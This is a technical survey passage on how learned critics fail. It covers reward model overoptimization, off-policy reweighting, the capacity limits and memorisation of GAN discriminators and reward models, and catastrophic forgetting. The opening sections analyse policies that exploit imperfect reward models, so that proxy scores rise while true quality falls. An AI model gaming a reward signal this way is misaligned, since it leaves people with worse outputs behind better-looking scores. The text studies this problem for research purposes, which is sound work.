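Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller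 model's own score kept rising.

With $d$ for the square root of the KL from the starting policy, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty above. For best-of-$n$, the KL is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 nats at $n = 100$, and the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The best-of-$n$ formula was chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

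Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores fell more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given KL, and had much the same effect as stopping early. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual fall in gold score to the policy leaving the reward model's training distribution, which is the coverage problem. They estimate that retraining the reward model on fresh labels $k$ times during optimization would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score, if the constants stayed the same each time.

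They could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, now supply one. In their model the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy with a KL budget of $K$, guided by $M$ comparisons, can then gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

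where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain point, extra optimisation can't help because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are best. The logarithm makes this limit hard to raise. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 lifts it by less than 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score reached by best-of-$n$ sampling, with $n$ up to 8,192, followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse in every setting, which is secure evidence of steeply diminishing returns, though the exact formula is less certain.

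### Low average error, high regret

Regret is the gap between the true reward a method achieves and the true reward of some better policy it could have matched. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how large the regret can be when a reward model has a low mean squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, on the starting policy's answers. For best-of-$N$ sampling they prove an upper bound that, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

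$$\frac{C^{*}}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^{2}}$$

for true rewards between 0 and 1. $C^{*}$ is the average squared density ratio between the better policy and the starting one. The first term shrinks with $N$, because more samples make it likelier that a good answer is among them. The second grows, because more samples also bring in more of the rare answers that the reward model overrates.

Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the regret does grow like $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, so the second term is not just a weakness of the proof. For a reward model with $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$, this is 0.1 at $N = 100$ and 1, the whole range of the reward, at $N = 10{,}000$, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) cites a related proof by Fluri and colleagues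 that a reward model with small training error can produce a policy with large regret once the distribution shifts.

Huang and colleagues propose a selection method in which an answer's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, whereas the tilted policy's grows exponentially. This limits the density ratio, and the method's guarantee does not get worse as $N$ increases. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-$N$ eventually fell as $N$ grew, while the new method's held up. Huang and colleagues also prove that every method has cases where its regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C^{*}\varepsilon^2}$, so poor coverage limits what any method can guarantee with a given reward model.

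### Reweighting old labels for a new policy

When a critic's training data have the wrong proportions, one remedy is to change them, as Ackermann and colleagues do for reward models. They observe that the usual reward model is an inconsistent estimate, meaning that it does not approach the right value even with unlimited data. This happens because, as described earlier, when a reward model can't match human preferences everywhere, training produces the compromise that fits best on the starting policy's outputs. More labels on those outputs only make the estimate of that compromise more precise.

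Their correction multiplies the loss on each labelled pair of answers by an importance weight,

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y^{+})\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y^{-})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^{+})\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y^{-})}$$

so that pairs typical of the current policy count for more. On average the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh pairs from the current policy, but it needs no new answers or labels. They prove that the weighted reward model approaches the best one for the current policy as labels accumulate, with an error bound proportional to the largest weight $W$. Since such bounds usually shrink with the square root of the number of labels, doubling $W$ means about four times as many labels for the same guarantee.

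Retraining after every policy update would take too many resources, so they retrain after every 100,000 training samples, for two or three rounds. Each round also penalises KL divergence from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge scored higher than a reference answer.

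| Task | Policy | Standard training | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot | Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The method did better in every row, though only the first row averages several runs. The gap for Pythia 2.8B is partly due to a weak baseline, since direct preference optimisation, a simpler method with no separate reward model, reached 64.8%. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the figure for Pythia 1B on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

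It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a separate single run with Pythia 1B, standard training scored 59.6%, changing only the KL reference raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without any change to the reward model. The weights were also very close to 1. To keep them stable, Ackermann and colleagues capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. No pair could weigh more than about 1.002, and a pair that the current policy produces a million times less often than the starting policy still weighed 0.986. The comparison runs kept the original reward model, so they don't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of retraining. Full-strength weights did work in a small two-dimensional test problem, where three rounds came close to the best possible policy and standard training stalled.

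The method also needs the starting policy's probability for every answer in the training data. Developers have these probabilities if they generated the answers with their own model and kept the model, but not if the answers came from people or from a commercial model that returns only text.

### When the weights stop helping

The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes effective sample size as the number of samples that really contribute to a weighted estimate. It is roughly the number of samples divided by the average squared weight. In the algebra example the average squared weight is 5, so 1,000 labelled solutions have an effective sample size of about 200. With preference data, each weight is the product of two ratios, so the average squared weight rises to 25 and 1,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 40.

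In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that accurate weighting needs about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples under fairly general conditions. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 comparisons, each between two answers, so the KL for a comparison is twice the KL for one answer. By this rule, full-strength weights would stop being reliable at about 6 nats per answer, roughly the KL of best-of-1,000 sampling. That limit may be optimistic, since *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case where the KL is finite but the estimate's mean squared error is infinite.

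Long answers reach the limit quickly. A whole answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token (a word or piece of a word), and *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of this weight grows exponentially with length. Single-token weights stay usable for longer, but they also fail. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on slightly outdated samples, the effective sample size had fallen below half the batch by the eleventh step. The average gap between the model being trained and the one that generated the samples was then 0.15 nats per token, which adds up to 15 nats over a 100-token answer.

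Capping or flattening the weights makes the estimate steadier, but it moves the critic back towards the compromise that suited the old policy. Once a few old comparisons carry nearly all the weight, the critic needs labels on the new policy's outputs.

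## How a critic's size limits what it sees and lets it memorise

The coverage bounds take a critic's error rate on the old policy as given. One cause of those errors is the critic's size, the number of adjustable parameters in its network. A critic with too few parameters can't detect certain differences between a policy and its reference data, however it is trained. One with very many can memorise its training examples instead of learning what they have in common. Theorists have studied the first problem mainly in discriminators, but memorisation affects reward models too.

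### Distances that samples cannot measure

GAN training aims to match two distributions, but the program only ever has samples from them. Arora and colleagues define generalisation with this in mind. For some measure of distance $d$, training generalises if, with high probability,

$$\big|\,d(p_{\text{ref}},\,p_{\text{policy}}) - d(\hat p_{\text{ref}},\,\hat p_{\text{policy}})\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

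where the hats mark samples and $\varepsilon$ is a small permitted error. In other words, the distance between the samples has to be a good guide to the distance between the full distributions. The samples must also be of polynomial size: their number may grow like a power of the data's dimension, but not exponentially.

Two standard distances fail this test. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original GAN game minimises when the discriminator is ideal. It is 0 for identical distributions and $\log 2$, its maximum, for distributions with no output in common. Two finite samples of photographs almost never share a picture, so the divergence between them is $\log 2$ even if both come from the same distribution.

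The Wasserstein distance is less strict, since it measures how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. But estimates of it from samples are still unreliable in high dimensions. Arora and colleagues take a bell-shaped cloud of points, scaled so that a typical point lies at distance 1 from the centre. Two random points are then about 1.4 apart. If we draw two samples from this cloud, hardly any point in one has a near neighbour in the other unless the samples are exponentially large in the dimension. The distance between the samples is therefore at least 1.1, though the true distance is zero because both come from the same distribution.

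The distance to the training sample can also understate the distance to the true distribution. A generator that only reproduces its training pictures is at a distance of almost zero from the training sample, but more than 1 from the true distribution. *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (2018) describes a way to check for this by comparing the generated pictures with real pictures held out of training. If the generator has been copying, its pictures should be much farther from the held-out pictures than from the training pictures.

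### A distance limited to one class of critics

Arora and colleagues' alternative is the neural net distance. It is the largest gap in average score that any critic in a given class can produce:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(p_{\text{ref}},p_{\text{policy}}) = \sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[D(x)]\,\Big|$$

$\mathcal F$ is the set of all discriminators with one architecture and $p$ parameters, and $\sup$ selects the largest gap among them. This distance does generalise once each sample contains at least about

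$$m \approx \frac{p\,\log(p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

items, leaving out constants and some slowly varying factors.

The proof begins with a single critic chosen in advance. The chance that its average score on $m$ samples is far from its true average falls exponentially as $m$ grows. The class contains infinitely many critics, but critics with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal scores, so a finite grid of them approximates the whole class. The logarithm of the grid's size is about $p\log(p/\varepsilon)$. When $m$ is as large as the formula requires, it is unlikely that any critic on the grid has a misleading average. Every critic in the class then has a sample average close to its true average, which is called uniform convergence.

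Suppose a generator only reproduces $m$ stored photographs, drawn at random from the reference distribution. By the same uniform convergence argument, every critic in the class gives these photographs an average score within $\varepsilon$ of the full distribution's. For critics with a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 million photographs, and the logarithm raises this somewhat. This is still a tiny fraction of all the photographs anyone could take.

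More training data would not help, because extra data make it easier to find the best critic in the class, and the result applies even to that critic. Only a larger critic or one with a different design could do better.

A small critic may be right that each picture it scores is a real photograph, yet fail to detect that the policy only repeats a fixed stock of them. Such a policy could earn the same high average score from every critic of that size, including critics that never trained with it. A high average score therefore doesn't show that a new policy covers everything in the reference data.

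### A new best critic for every generator

These theorems are about the neural net distance, which is a maximum over critics, and the critic that attains it can change whenever the generator does. Arora and colleagues extend their result to every generator in a training run, provided there are no more than $e^p$ of them, a limit that doesn't matter in practice. Training requires new samples from each generator but can reuse the same real data, because the half of the proof that deals with real data doesn't involve the generator. The extended guarantee still covers only the distance, and therefore the best critic for each generator, so it does not imply that a critic trained against the first generator works on the second.

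A class with only two critics shows the difference. One responds to colour and the other to texture, and their average scores are as follows.

| Critic | Real pictures | First generator | Second generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Texture | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The first generator is at distance 0.4 from the real pictures, as measured by the colour critic, and the second is at distance 0.5, as measured by the texture critic. Training against the first generator selects the colour critic, which cannot distinguish the second generator's pictures from real ones at all. Large enough samples would give accurate estimates of all six averages, so generalisation in Arora and colleagues' sense would hold even though the frozen critic failed completely on the second generator.

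Uniform convergence implies that a single frozen critic's average score on the real training data is close to its average on real data in general, even though the critic was trained on those data. The same is true of its average on the old generator's training samples and on that generator's outputs in general. This guarantee doesn't extend to a new generator, and estimating the critic's average there requires samples from that generator.

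Measuring a critic's average score on a new policy takes few samples. Because the critic was fixed before those samples were drawn, the estimate doesn't have to hold for a whole class of critics, and the critic's size $p$ drops out of the calculation. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 185 outputs are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. A large gap between the new policy's average and the reference average shows that the two distributions differ, but a small gap doesn't show that they match, because the critic may be responding to the wrong feature.

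### Large enough to discriminate, small enough to generalise

*On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) argues that the critic class must be large enough that a distance of zero implies identical distributions, but small enough that a finite sample gives a fair estimate of the distance.

The first requirement is weak enough that networks with a single neuron meet it, provided the neuron's response is not a polynomial. If two distributions give the same average for every such neuron, they also give the same average for every weighted sum of these neurons. These sums can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so the distributions must be identical.

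This doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues, because training never reaches a distance of exactly zero, and a small distance can hide a large difference. Zhang and colleagues compare the single-neuron distance, $d_{\mathcal F}$, with the bounded Lipschitz distance, a relative of the Wasserstein distance. For one common type of neuron and data of dimension $n$, the stronger distance is at most of the order of

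$$d_{\mathcal F}^{\;2/(n+3)}$$

if one ignores logarithms. In three dimensions, a single-neuron distance of 0.01 limits the stronger distance to about 0.2. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 dimensions, and the same 0.01 then gives a limit of 0.999, which is practically no limit. Larger networks give a stronger distance, and this is the case for using them.

The cost appears in the second requirement. Suppose a generator is trained on $m$ real examples. Compared with the best generator available, its true neural distance from the reference is larger by at most

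$$2R_m + 2\Delta\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{m}} + \varepsilon$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $\Delta$ is the largest possible score, and $\varepsilon$ is how far training stopped short of its optimum. $R_m$ is the Rademacher complexity of the critic class, which measures how well its critics can fit labels assigned to $m$ real examples by coin flips. The range of possible generators doesn't enter the bound. Enlarging the critic class raises $R_m$, and shrinking it tightens the bound on a distance that means less.

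Zhang and colleagues also connect the neural distance to the KL divergence. A small neural distance limits the KL divergence only if weighted sums of the available critics can represent or closely approximate the log density ratio, which is the ideal critic's score. Real pictures tend to occupy such thin regions of the space of possible images that this ratio may be enormous or undefined. A generator that does well against an ordinary discriminator may therefore still cover the reference data very poorly.

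### Counting the faces a generator can draw

Arora and colleagues proved that a generator with little variety could fool every critic of a given size, but left open whether trained generators have so little variety. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested this using the birthday paradox: in a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Similarly, if a generator can produce $N$ equally likely pictures, a batch of about $\sqrt N$ will probably contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang generated a batch, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs for duplicates by eye. If batches of size $s$ often contained duplicates, they estimated that the generator could produce about $s^2$ distinct pictures.

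Arora and Zhang trained three kinds of GAN on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For a standard design called DCGAN, and for a mixture of three such generators, a batch of about 400 faces had at least an even chance of containing a duplicate. Squaring the batch size gives a rough estimate of the number of distinct faces, here about 160,000, which is fewer than in the training data. A third design, ALI, needed batches of 1,000, which suggests a million faces. If all faces were equally likely, an even chance at 400 would correspond to about 115,000 faces, and the 90% chance they report for batches of 640 would correspond to about 89,000.

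On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 6,000 in each of ten classes, the best generator of the time had much less variety in some classes than in others. Batches of 50 were enough to find duplicate cars or frogs, so the generator may have produced only about 2,500 distinct pictures of each. Finding duplicate aeroplanes, birds, deer or ships took batches of 500. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training picture, so the generator wasn't simply copying.

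Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes. The variety of the generated images grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, roughly as the theory suggests, though they call this a crude first test. For a discriminator with a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 million, several hundred times the variety they found. By the theorem, this much variety is certainly enough to fool every discriminator of that size, but much less may be enough in practice. Training may also have failed to find the best discriminator.

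A known weakness of the test is that a single picture making up 10% of the output will soon produce duplicates, even if the other pictures never repeat. The results for bedrooms were inconclusive, partly because about 5% of the generated pictures shared the same pattern of noise.

### Discriminators that memorise photographs

Larger discriminators might register more of these differences, but they can also memorise. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, which set a new standard for generating pictures of ImageNet's thousand kinds of object. Its discriminator for 128 by 128 pixel pictures had 88 million parameters, while ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs. That is far fewer than Arora and colleagues' sample size, which would exceed 88 million photographs even at $\varepsilon = 1$, where scores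 between 0 and 1 can be as wrong as possible.

Brock and colleagues tested their discriminators on real photographs from the training set and from a separate validation set. The discriminators classified over 98% of the training photographs as real, but only 50–55% of the validation photographs. Brock and colleagues concluded that the discriminators were memorising the training data. They did not regard this as a fault, because they thought a discriminator should distil the training data and give the generator a useful signal, and did not need to generalise. This is reasonable if the developers want only the generator, but it does not help anyone who wants to use the discriminator as a judge.

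The two aims conflicted in their experiments. Validation accuracy stayed in the same range whichever method they used to restrain the discriminator. Shrinking the discriminator or adding dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, should have reduced its capacity to memorise, but both made the results worse.

They also froze a discriminator partway through a run and kept training the generator against it. The generator's pictures collapsed at once, and the discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, rose above 300. Since the discriminator was no longer changing, the rise must have come from extremely high scores for the ruined pictures.

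In co-training, a discriminator memorises mainly the real pictures, because they stay the same throughout while the generated ones are always new. *Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training* (Valvano, Leo and Tsaftaris, 2021) describes how a discriminator can end up accepting the real examples it has memorised and rejecting everything else.

### Good outputs that are new

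A critic that memorises its training data underrates the policies we would most like it to recognise. If an unseen policy produced pictures from the true distribution of photographs, which is the best any generator could do, a BigGAN discriminator would accept only 50–55% of them, as it does with validation photographs. It would accept more than 98% of the pictures from a policy that replayed the training photographs.

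The effect on ranking is less clear. The BigGAN discriminators' loss was close to zero late in training, so they must have rejected nearly all of their own generator's new pictures. A discriminator that accepts half of all new photographs and almost no generated ones has a badly placed threshold, but its scores still carry information. Brock and colleagues call 50–55% accuracy no better than random guessing. That is true for accepting or rejecting new photographs, but it doesn't show whether the discriminator could rank a good new picture above a bad one, especially when both come from a different generator.

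Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, offer a measure that bears more directly on ranking:

$$r_v = \frac{t - v}{t - g}$$

Here $t$, $v$ and $g$ are the discriminator's average scores for real training pictures, real validation pictures and generated pictures. If these averages are 4, 0 and −4, then $r_v$ is 0.5. A threshold at zero may reject about half of the validation pictures, but on average they still score well above the generated ones. At $r_v = 1$ the discriminator gives new real pictures the same average score as generated ones, so on average it no longer scores good new outputs higher.

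Karras and colleagues trained face generators on subsets of a collection of 70,000 photographs. As training went on, the discriminator's scores for validation pictures grew closer to its scores for generated ones, and the generator's quality began to fall. This happened sooner with less data. To counter it, they applied random shifts, rotations and colour changes to the pictures the discriminator received, both real and generated, and did so more often as signs of overfitting increased. Generators then trained successfully on just a few thousand pictures. But when the training set was the full collection plus its mirror images, every kind of change made the generators worse. They judged the method by the quality of the generators, so it is only a plausible guess that the discriminators also became better judges of other generators.

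Valvano and colleagues set out to make a discriminator reusable. Their policy was a network that outlines parts of the heart in medical scans, and the discriminator learned to distinguish its outlines from those drawn by experts. They kept showing the discriminator deliberately damaged outlines, labelled as fake, until the end of training so that it wouldn't memorise the experts' outlines or forget what bad ones look like. They also shifted and rotated the outlines, added noise, and limited how sharply the discriminator's scores could change, to keep it from changing much late in training.

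After training, the frozen discriminator was used to adjust the outlining network separately for each new scan. On one dataset, the average overlap with the experts' outlines was 70.0% for an ordinary GAN, 71.2% with most of these precautions, and 72.4% with the adjustments added. The last gain is modest evidence that the discriminator worked on new patients, though only with the network it had trained with. The discriminator was also never given the scan itself, so a realistic outline of the wrong heart would have scored well.

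### Memorisation in reward models

Reward models also memorise their training data. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, reports that a reward model's performance collapsed when it trained on the same data a second time. Cohere's developers therefore used each comparison only once, training first on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones.

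Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a reward model memorised each comparison in a dataset. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter model separately on 25 overlapping subsets, with each comparison included in 20 subsets and left out of 5. A comparison's score is the average probability the model gave to the human choice when trained on that comparison, minus the average when it wasn't. For example, averages of 0.95 and 0.40 give a score of 0.55, which means that the model got the comparison right largely because it had seen the answer.

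Verhoeven and colleagues used two datasets of human preferences. PRISM has about 58,000 comparisons, with answers from 21 language models, and Community Alignment has 137,000, with every answer from a single model. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was highest after one pass through the data, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment. It fell to 63% and 69% after three passes, which is when they measured memorisation. This decline is much milder than Cohere's collapse, perhaps because they adjusted only about 2% of the model's parameters, which tends to reduce memorisation.

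Verhoeven and colleagues found that a reward model mostly memorised easy comparisons, in which people strongly preferred one answer, rather than hard exceptions to general rules. This is likely because widening the score gap on a pair that the model already ranks correctly is a safe way to lower the Bradley-Terry loss. In PRISM, the training loss explicitly encouraged wider gaps on such pairs, but the same pattern appeared in the other dataset, where the loss did not.

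In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward model never received the language models' names, but it could pick up their styles. It came to favour certain language models, largely the ones people also favoured, and memorised the cases where a usually preferred one had lost. On comparisons outside its training data, it did much worse when people had rejected a favoured language model's answer. It also relied more heavily on length and on whether the answer complied with the request, so it had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal or a very short answer.

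These are statistical associations, and the individual estimates are noisy because each comparison has only five held-out runs. A smaller repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but neither model is large by current standards. The subsets held out particular users, not particular language models, so the accuracy figures do not cover answers from a new, 22nd model. The reward model would not have been trained on that model's wins and losses, so it could judge an answer only by its resemblance to answers from models in the training data and by cues such as length. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore recommend benchmarks that hold out whole response models.

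## Forgetting earlier policies, and training on a pool of them

A critic can also fail on policies whose outputs it was trained on. In co-training, the critic trains only briefly on each version of the policy, and every update changes the same parameters to suit the newest outputs. By the end of a run, it may accept outputs that it correctly rejected near the start. This is usually called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability to do an old task as it learns a new one.

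### A new task at every update

Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, describe GAN training as a series of classification tasks. In each task, the discriminator has to separate real data from the current generator's outputs, and each generator update changes the task. They identify two causes of forgetting. Gradient descent computes each update from the current outputs alone, so it does nothing to preserve the discriminator's classifications of earlier outputs. And if the new task needs different features, learning them overwrites the old ones.

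Thanh-Tung and Tran's smallest example has one dimension. The real data are a single point at 0, and the generator produces a single point, say at +1. They prove that the best discriminator of a simple type gives scores that never rise from left to right. It correctly scores +1 below the real point, but it would score a fake at −1 at least as high as the real point. The generator moves left toward higher scores and passes 0, the slope of the discriminator's scores then reverses, and the two oscillate. When they added one old fake point from the other side of 0 to the training data, the discriminator learned scores that peak at the real point, and the generator settled close to it.

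A better memory would solve only part of a discriminator's problem, because its target also changes. In the three-answer example, suppose a run starts at policy P, whose failures are mostly wrong answers, and ends at policy Q, whose failures are mostly refusals. The ideal critic's score for a wrong answer rises from 0.22 to 0.67, so a discriminator that followed this target perfectly would end up accepting the wrong answers it used to reject. With truth labels, the correct verdict on a wrong answer stays the same, so overwriting is the only remaining problem.

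### Failures that come back

If the discriminator forgets earlier fakes, the generator can return to an old failure. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) show this in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, using real data in eight small clusters arranged in a circle. The generator at first puts all its points near one cluster. The discriminator learns to reject them, and the generator moves to another cluster. This repeats clockwise around the circle until the generator returns to the first cluster, and by then the discriminator no longer rejects points there. In Thanh-Tung and Tran's version of this experiment, the discriminator at step 3,500 classified the fakes from step 3,000 as real. It gave high scores to almost anything far from the current fakes, whether or not there were real data nearby.

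Liang and colleagues also measured forgetting on images. They trained a GAN on handwritten digits and saved a set of 70,000 generated digits at regular intervals. They then trained a fresh discriminator on each set in order, without the earlier sets, and tested how many of the earlier fakes it still recognised. Its accuracy on one set fell steeply as soon as it trained on the next. The discriminator here trained to convergence on each generator's output, which never happens in normal co-training, so the size of the drop may not carry over.

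Thanh-Tung and Tran tracked a discriminator's scores for a fixed group of generated digits during co-training, from step 10,000 to step 200,000, and the score for the same picture varied seemingly at random. The problem was milder for a convolutional network (a design suited to images) trained on celebrity faces. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are more varied, a network of the same design could not even distinguish real photographs from noisy copies.

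Chen and colleagues found forgetting in an ordinary classifier trained without a generator. They trained it to pick out one of CIFAR-10's ten classes for 1,000 steps, then another class for the next 1,000, and so on. Accuracy fell almost to 50%, the level of guessing, at every switch. This is partly built into the test, since a network that has just learned to pick out aeroplanes hasn't yet been trained to pick out cars. Accuracy also dropped substantially when training returned to the first class at step 10,000, which is stronger evidence of forgetting.

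### Storing old outputs

The most direct remedy is a replay pool. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) used one in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, where a network makes computer-drawn pictures of eyes look like photographs. They argued that the discriminator should be able to reject every picture the network has ever produced, because all of them are fakes. Half of the generated pictures in each discriminator batch came from the current network and half from a buffer of older ones. After each step, half a batch of new pictures replaced randomly chosen ones in the buffer. If the buffer is 100 times the size of a batch, a picture stays for 200 steps on average, so the oldest failures still disappear eventually.

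In the three-answer example, an ideal discriminator scores good answers 0.78, wrong ones 0.33 and refusals 0.20 when half of the policy outputs in its training data come from P and half from Q. It therefore rejects both kinds of failure. The table gives each critic's accuracy at telling a policy's outputs from the reference. It includes policy R, which no critic was trained on and which gives good answers more often than the reference does.

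| Ideal critic trained against | Accuracy on P | Accuracy on Q | Accuracy on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 75% | 60% | 41% |
| Q | 50% | 80% | 48% |
| Half P, half Q | 75% | 75% | 40% |

The pool gives good accuracy on both of its members, at a small cost on Q, and does nothing for R.

Another objection, from Liang and colleagues, is that a buffer of stored outputs halves the number of current outputs in each batch. Thanh-Tung and Tran add that the number of samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension, so a buffer of pictures is a very incomplete record of an old generator.

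### Training against several past opponents

Another option is to store old models instead of their outputs. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2017), in *An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain the idea with rock, paper, scissors. A player who always makes the same move loses to an opponent who knows it, and one who keeps switching to beat the opponent's last move ends up cycling through the moves. Choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability guarantees an average result of zero. Their method, Chekhov GAN, likewise looks for good mixtures of generators and of discriminators.

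The practical version keeps one queue of past generators and another of past discriminators. Each update to the generator or discriminator uses the average payoff against all the models in the opposing queue. Periodically, the current model replaces the oldest one in its own queue. Grnarova and colleagues found it better to replace models less often as training went on, which spaces out the stored models.

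One test of Chekhov GAN used pictures that combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. Averaged over ten runs, an ordinary GAN produced 629 of them, and Chekhov GAN produced 743 with five stored models and 795 with ten. The spread between runs also fell, from 121 to 37. On celebrity faces, the ordinary GAN seemed to miss the kinds of images in about 3,000 of 50,000 test photographs, and Chekhov GAN in about 1,400, but the spread between runs was larger than either average. These tests measured only the generators, but a later section describes a tournament that tested a Chekhov discriminator against generators from other runs.

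### What low regret guarantees

The theory behind Chekhov GAN comes from online learning, the study of decisions made in sequence without knowledge of what comes next. Regret has a different meaning there from the reward gap described earlier. Let $g_t(v)$ be the payoff of critic $v$ against the generator of round $t$, and let $v_t$ be the critic actually used in that round. After $T$ rounds the critic's regret is

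$$\max_{v}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(v)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(v_t)$$

The first term is the total for the best single critic, chosen with hindsight. Grnarova and colleagues use an update rule that keeps the regret below $Ld\sqrt{2T}$, where $L$ limits how fast the payoff can change with the critic's parameters and $d$ is the width of the allowed range of parameters. Dividing by $T$ gives a bound of $Ld\sqrt{2/T}$ on the average shortfall, and this bound becomes ten times smaller with a hundred times as many rounds. On average over the generators faced so far, the critics therefore do nearly as well as the best fixed critic would have done.

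Low regret doesn't guarantee that a critic can judge the next generator. Suppose that 1,000 generators in a row get colours wrong and the next one gets textures wrong. A critic that responds only to colour may have no regret after 1,000 rounds and still be useless in round 1,001. Low regret also doesn't rule out forgetting. If each critic were the best possible one for its own generator, the regret would be zero or negative, even if the last critic accepted everything the first generator produced. Finally, regret only compares the critics with the best fixed critic, which may be poor if no single critic can handle all the generators.

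Grnarova and colleagues also prove that if the generator's regret is low too, the two collections of models form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side could gain much by changing alone. Their proof requires a discriminator with a single layer and a procedure that finds the best generator at every step, and deep networks satisfy neither condition. A later section covers what an equilibrium implies about a critic, including a verifier trained against a mixture of earlier provers.

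### Penalties on forgetting

Liang and colleagues store neither outputs nor opponents. They adapt elastic weight consolidation, a method developed for networks that learn one task after another. It adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is a parameter's current value, $\theta_i^{*}$ its value after the earlier tasks, and $F_i$ an estimate of how much those tasks depended on it. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Parameters that mattered earlier become harder to change, and the rest stay free to fit the new generator.

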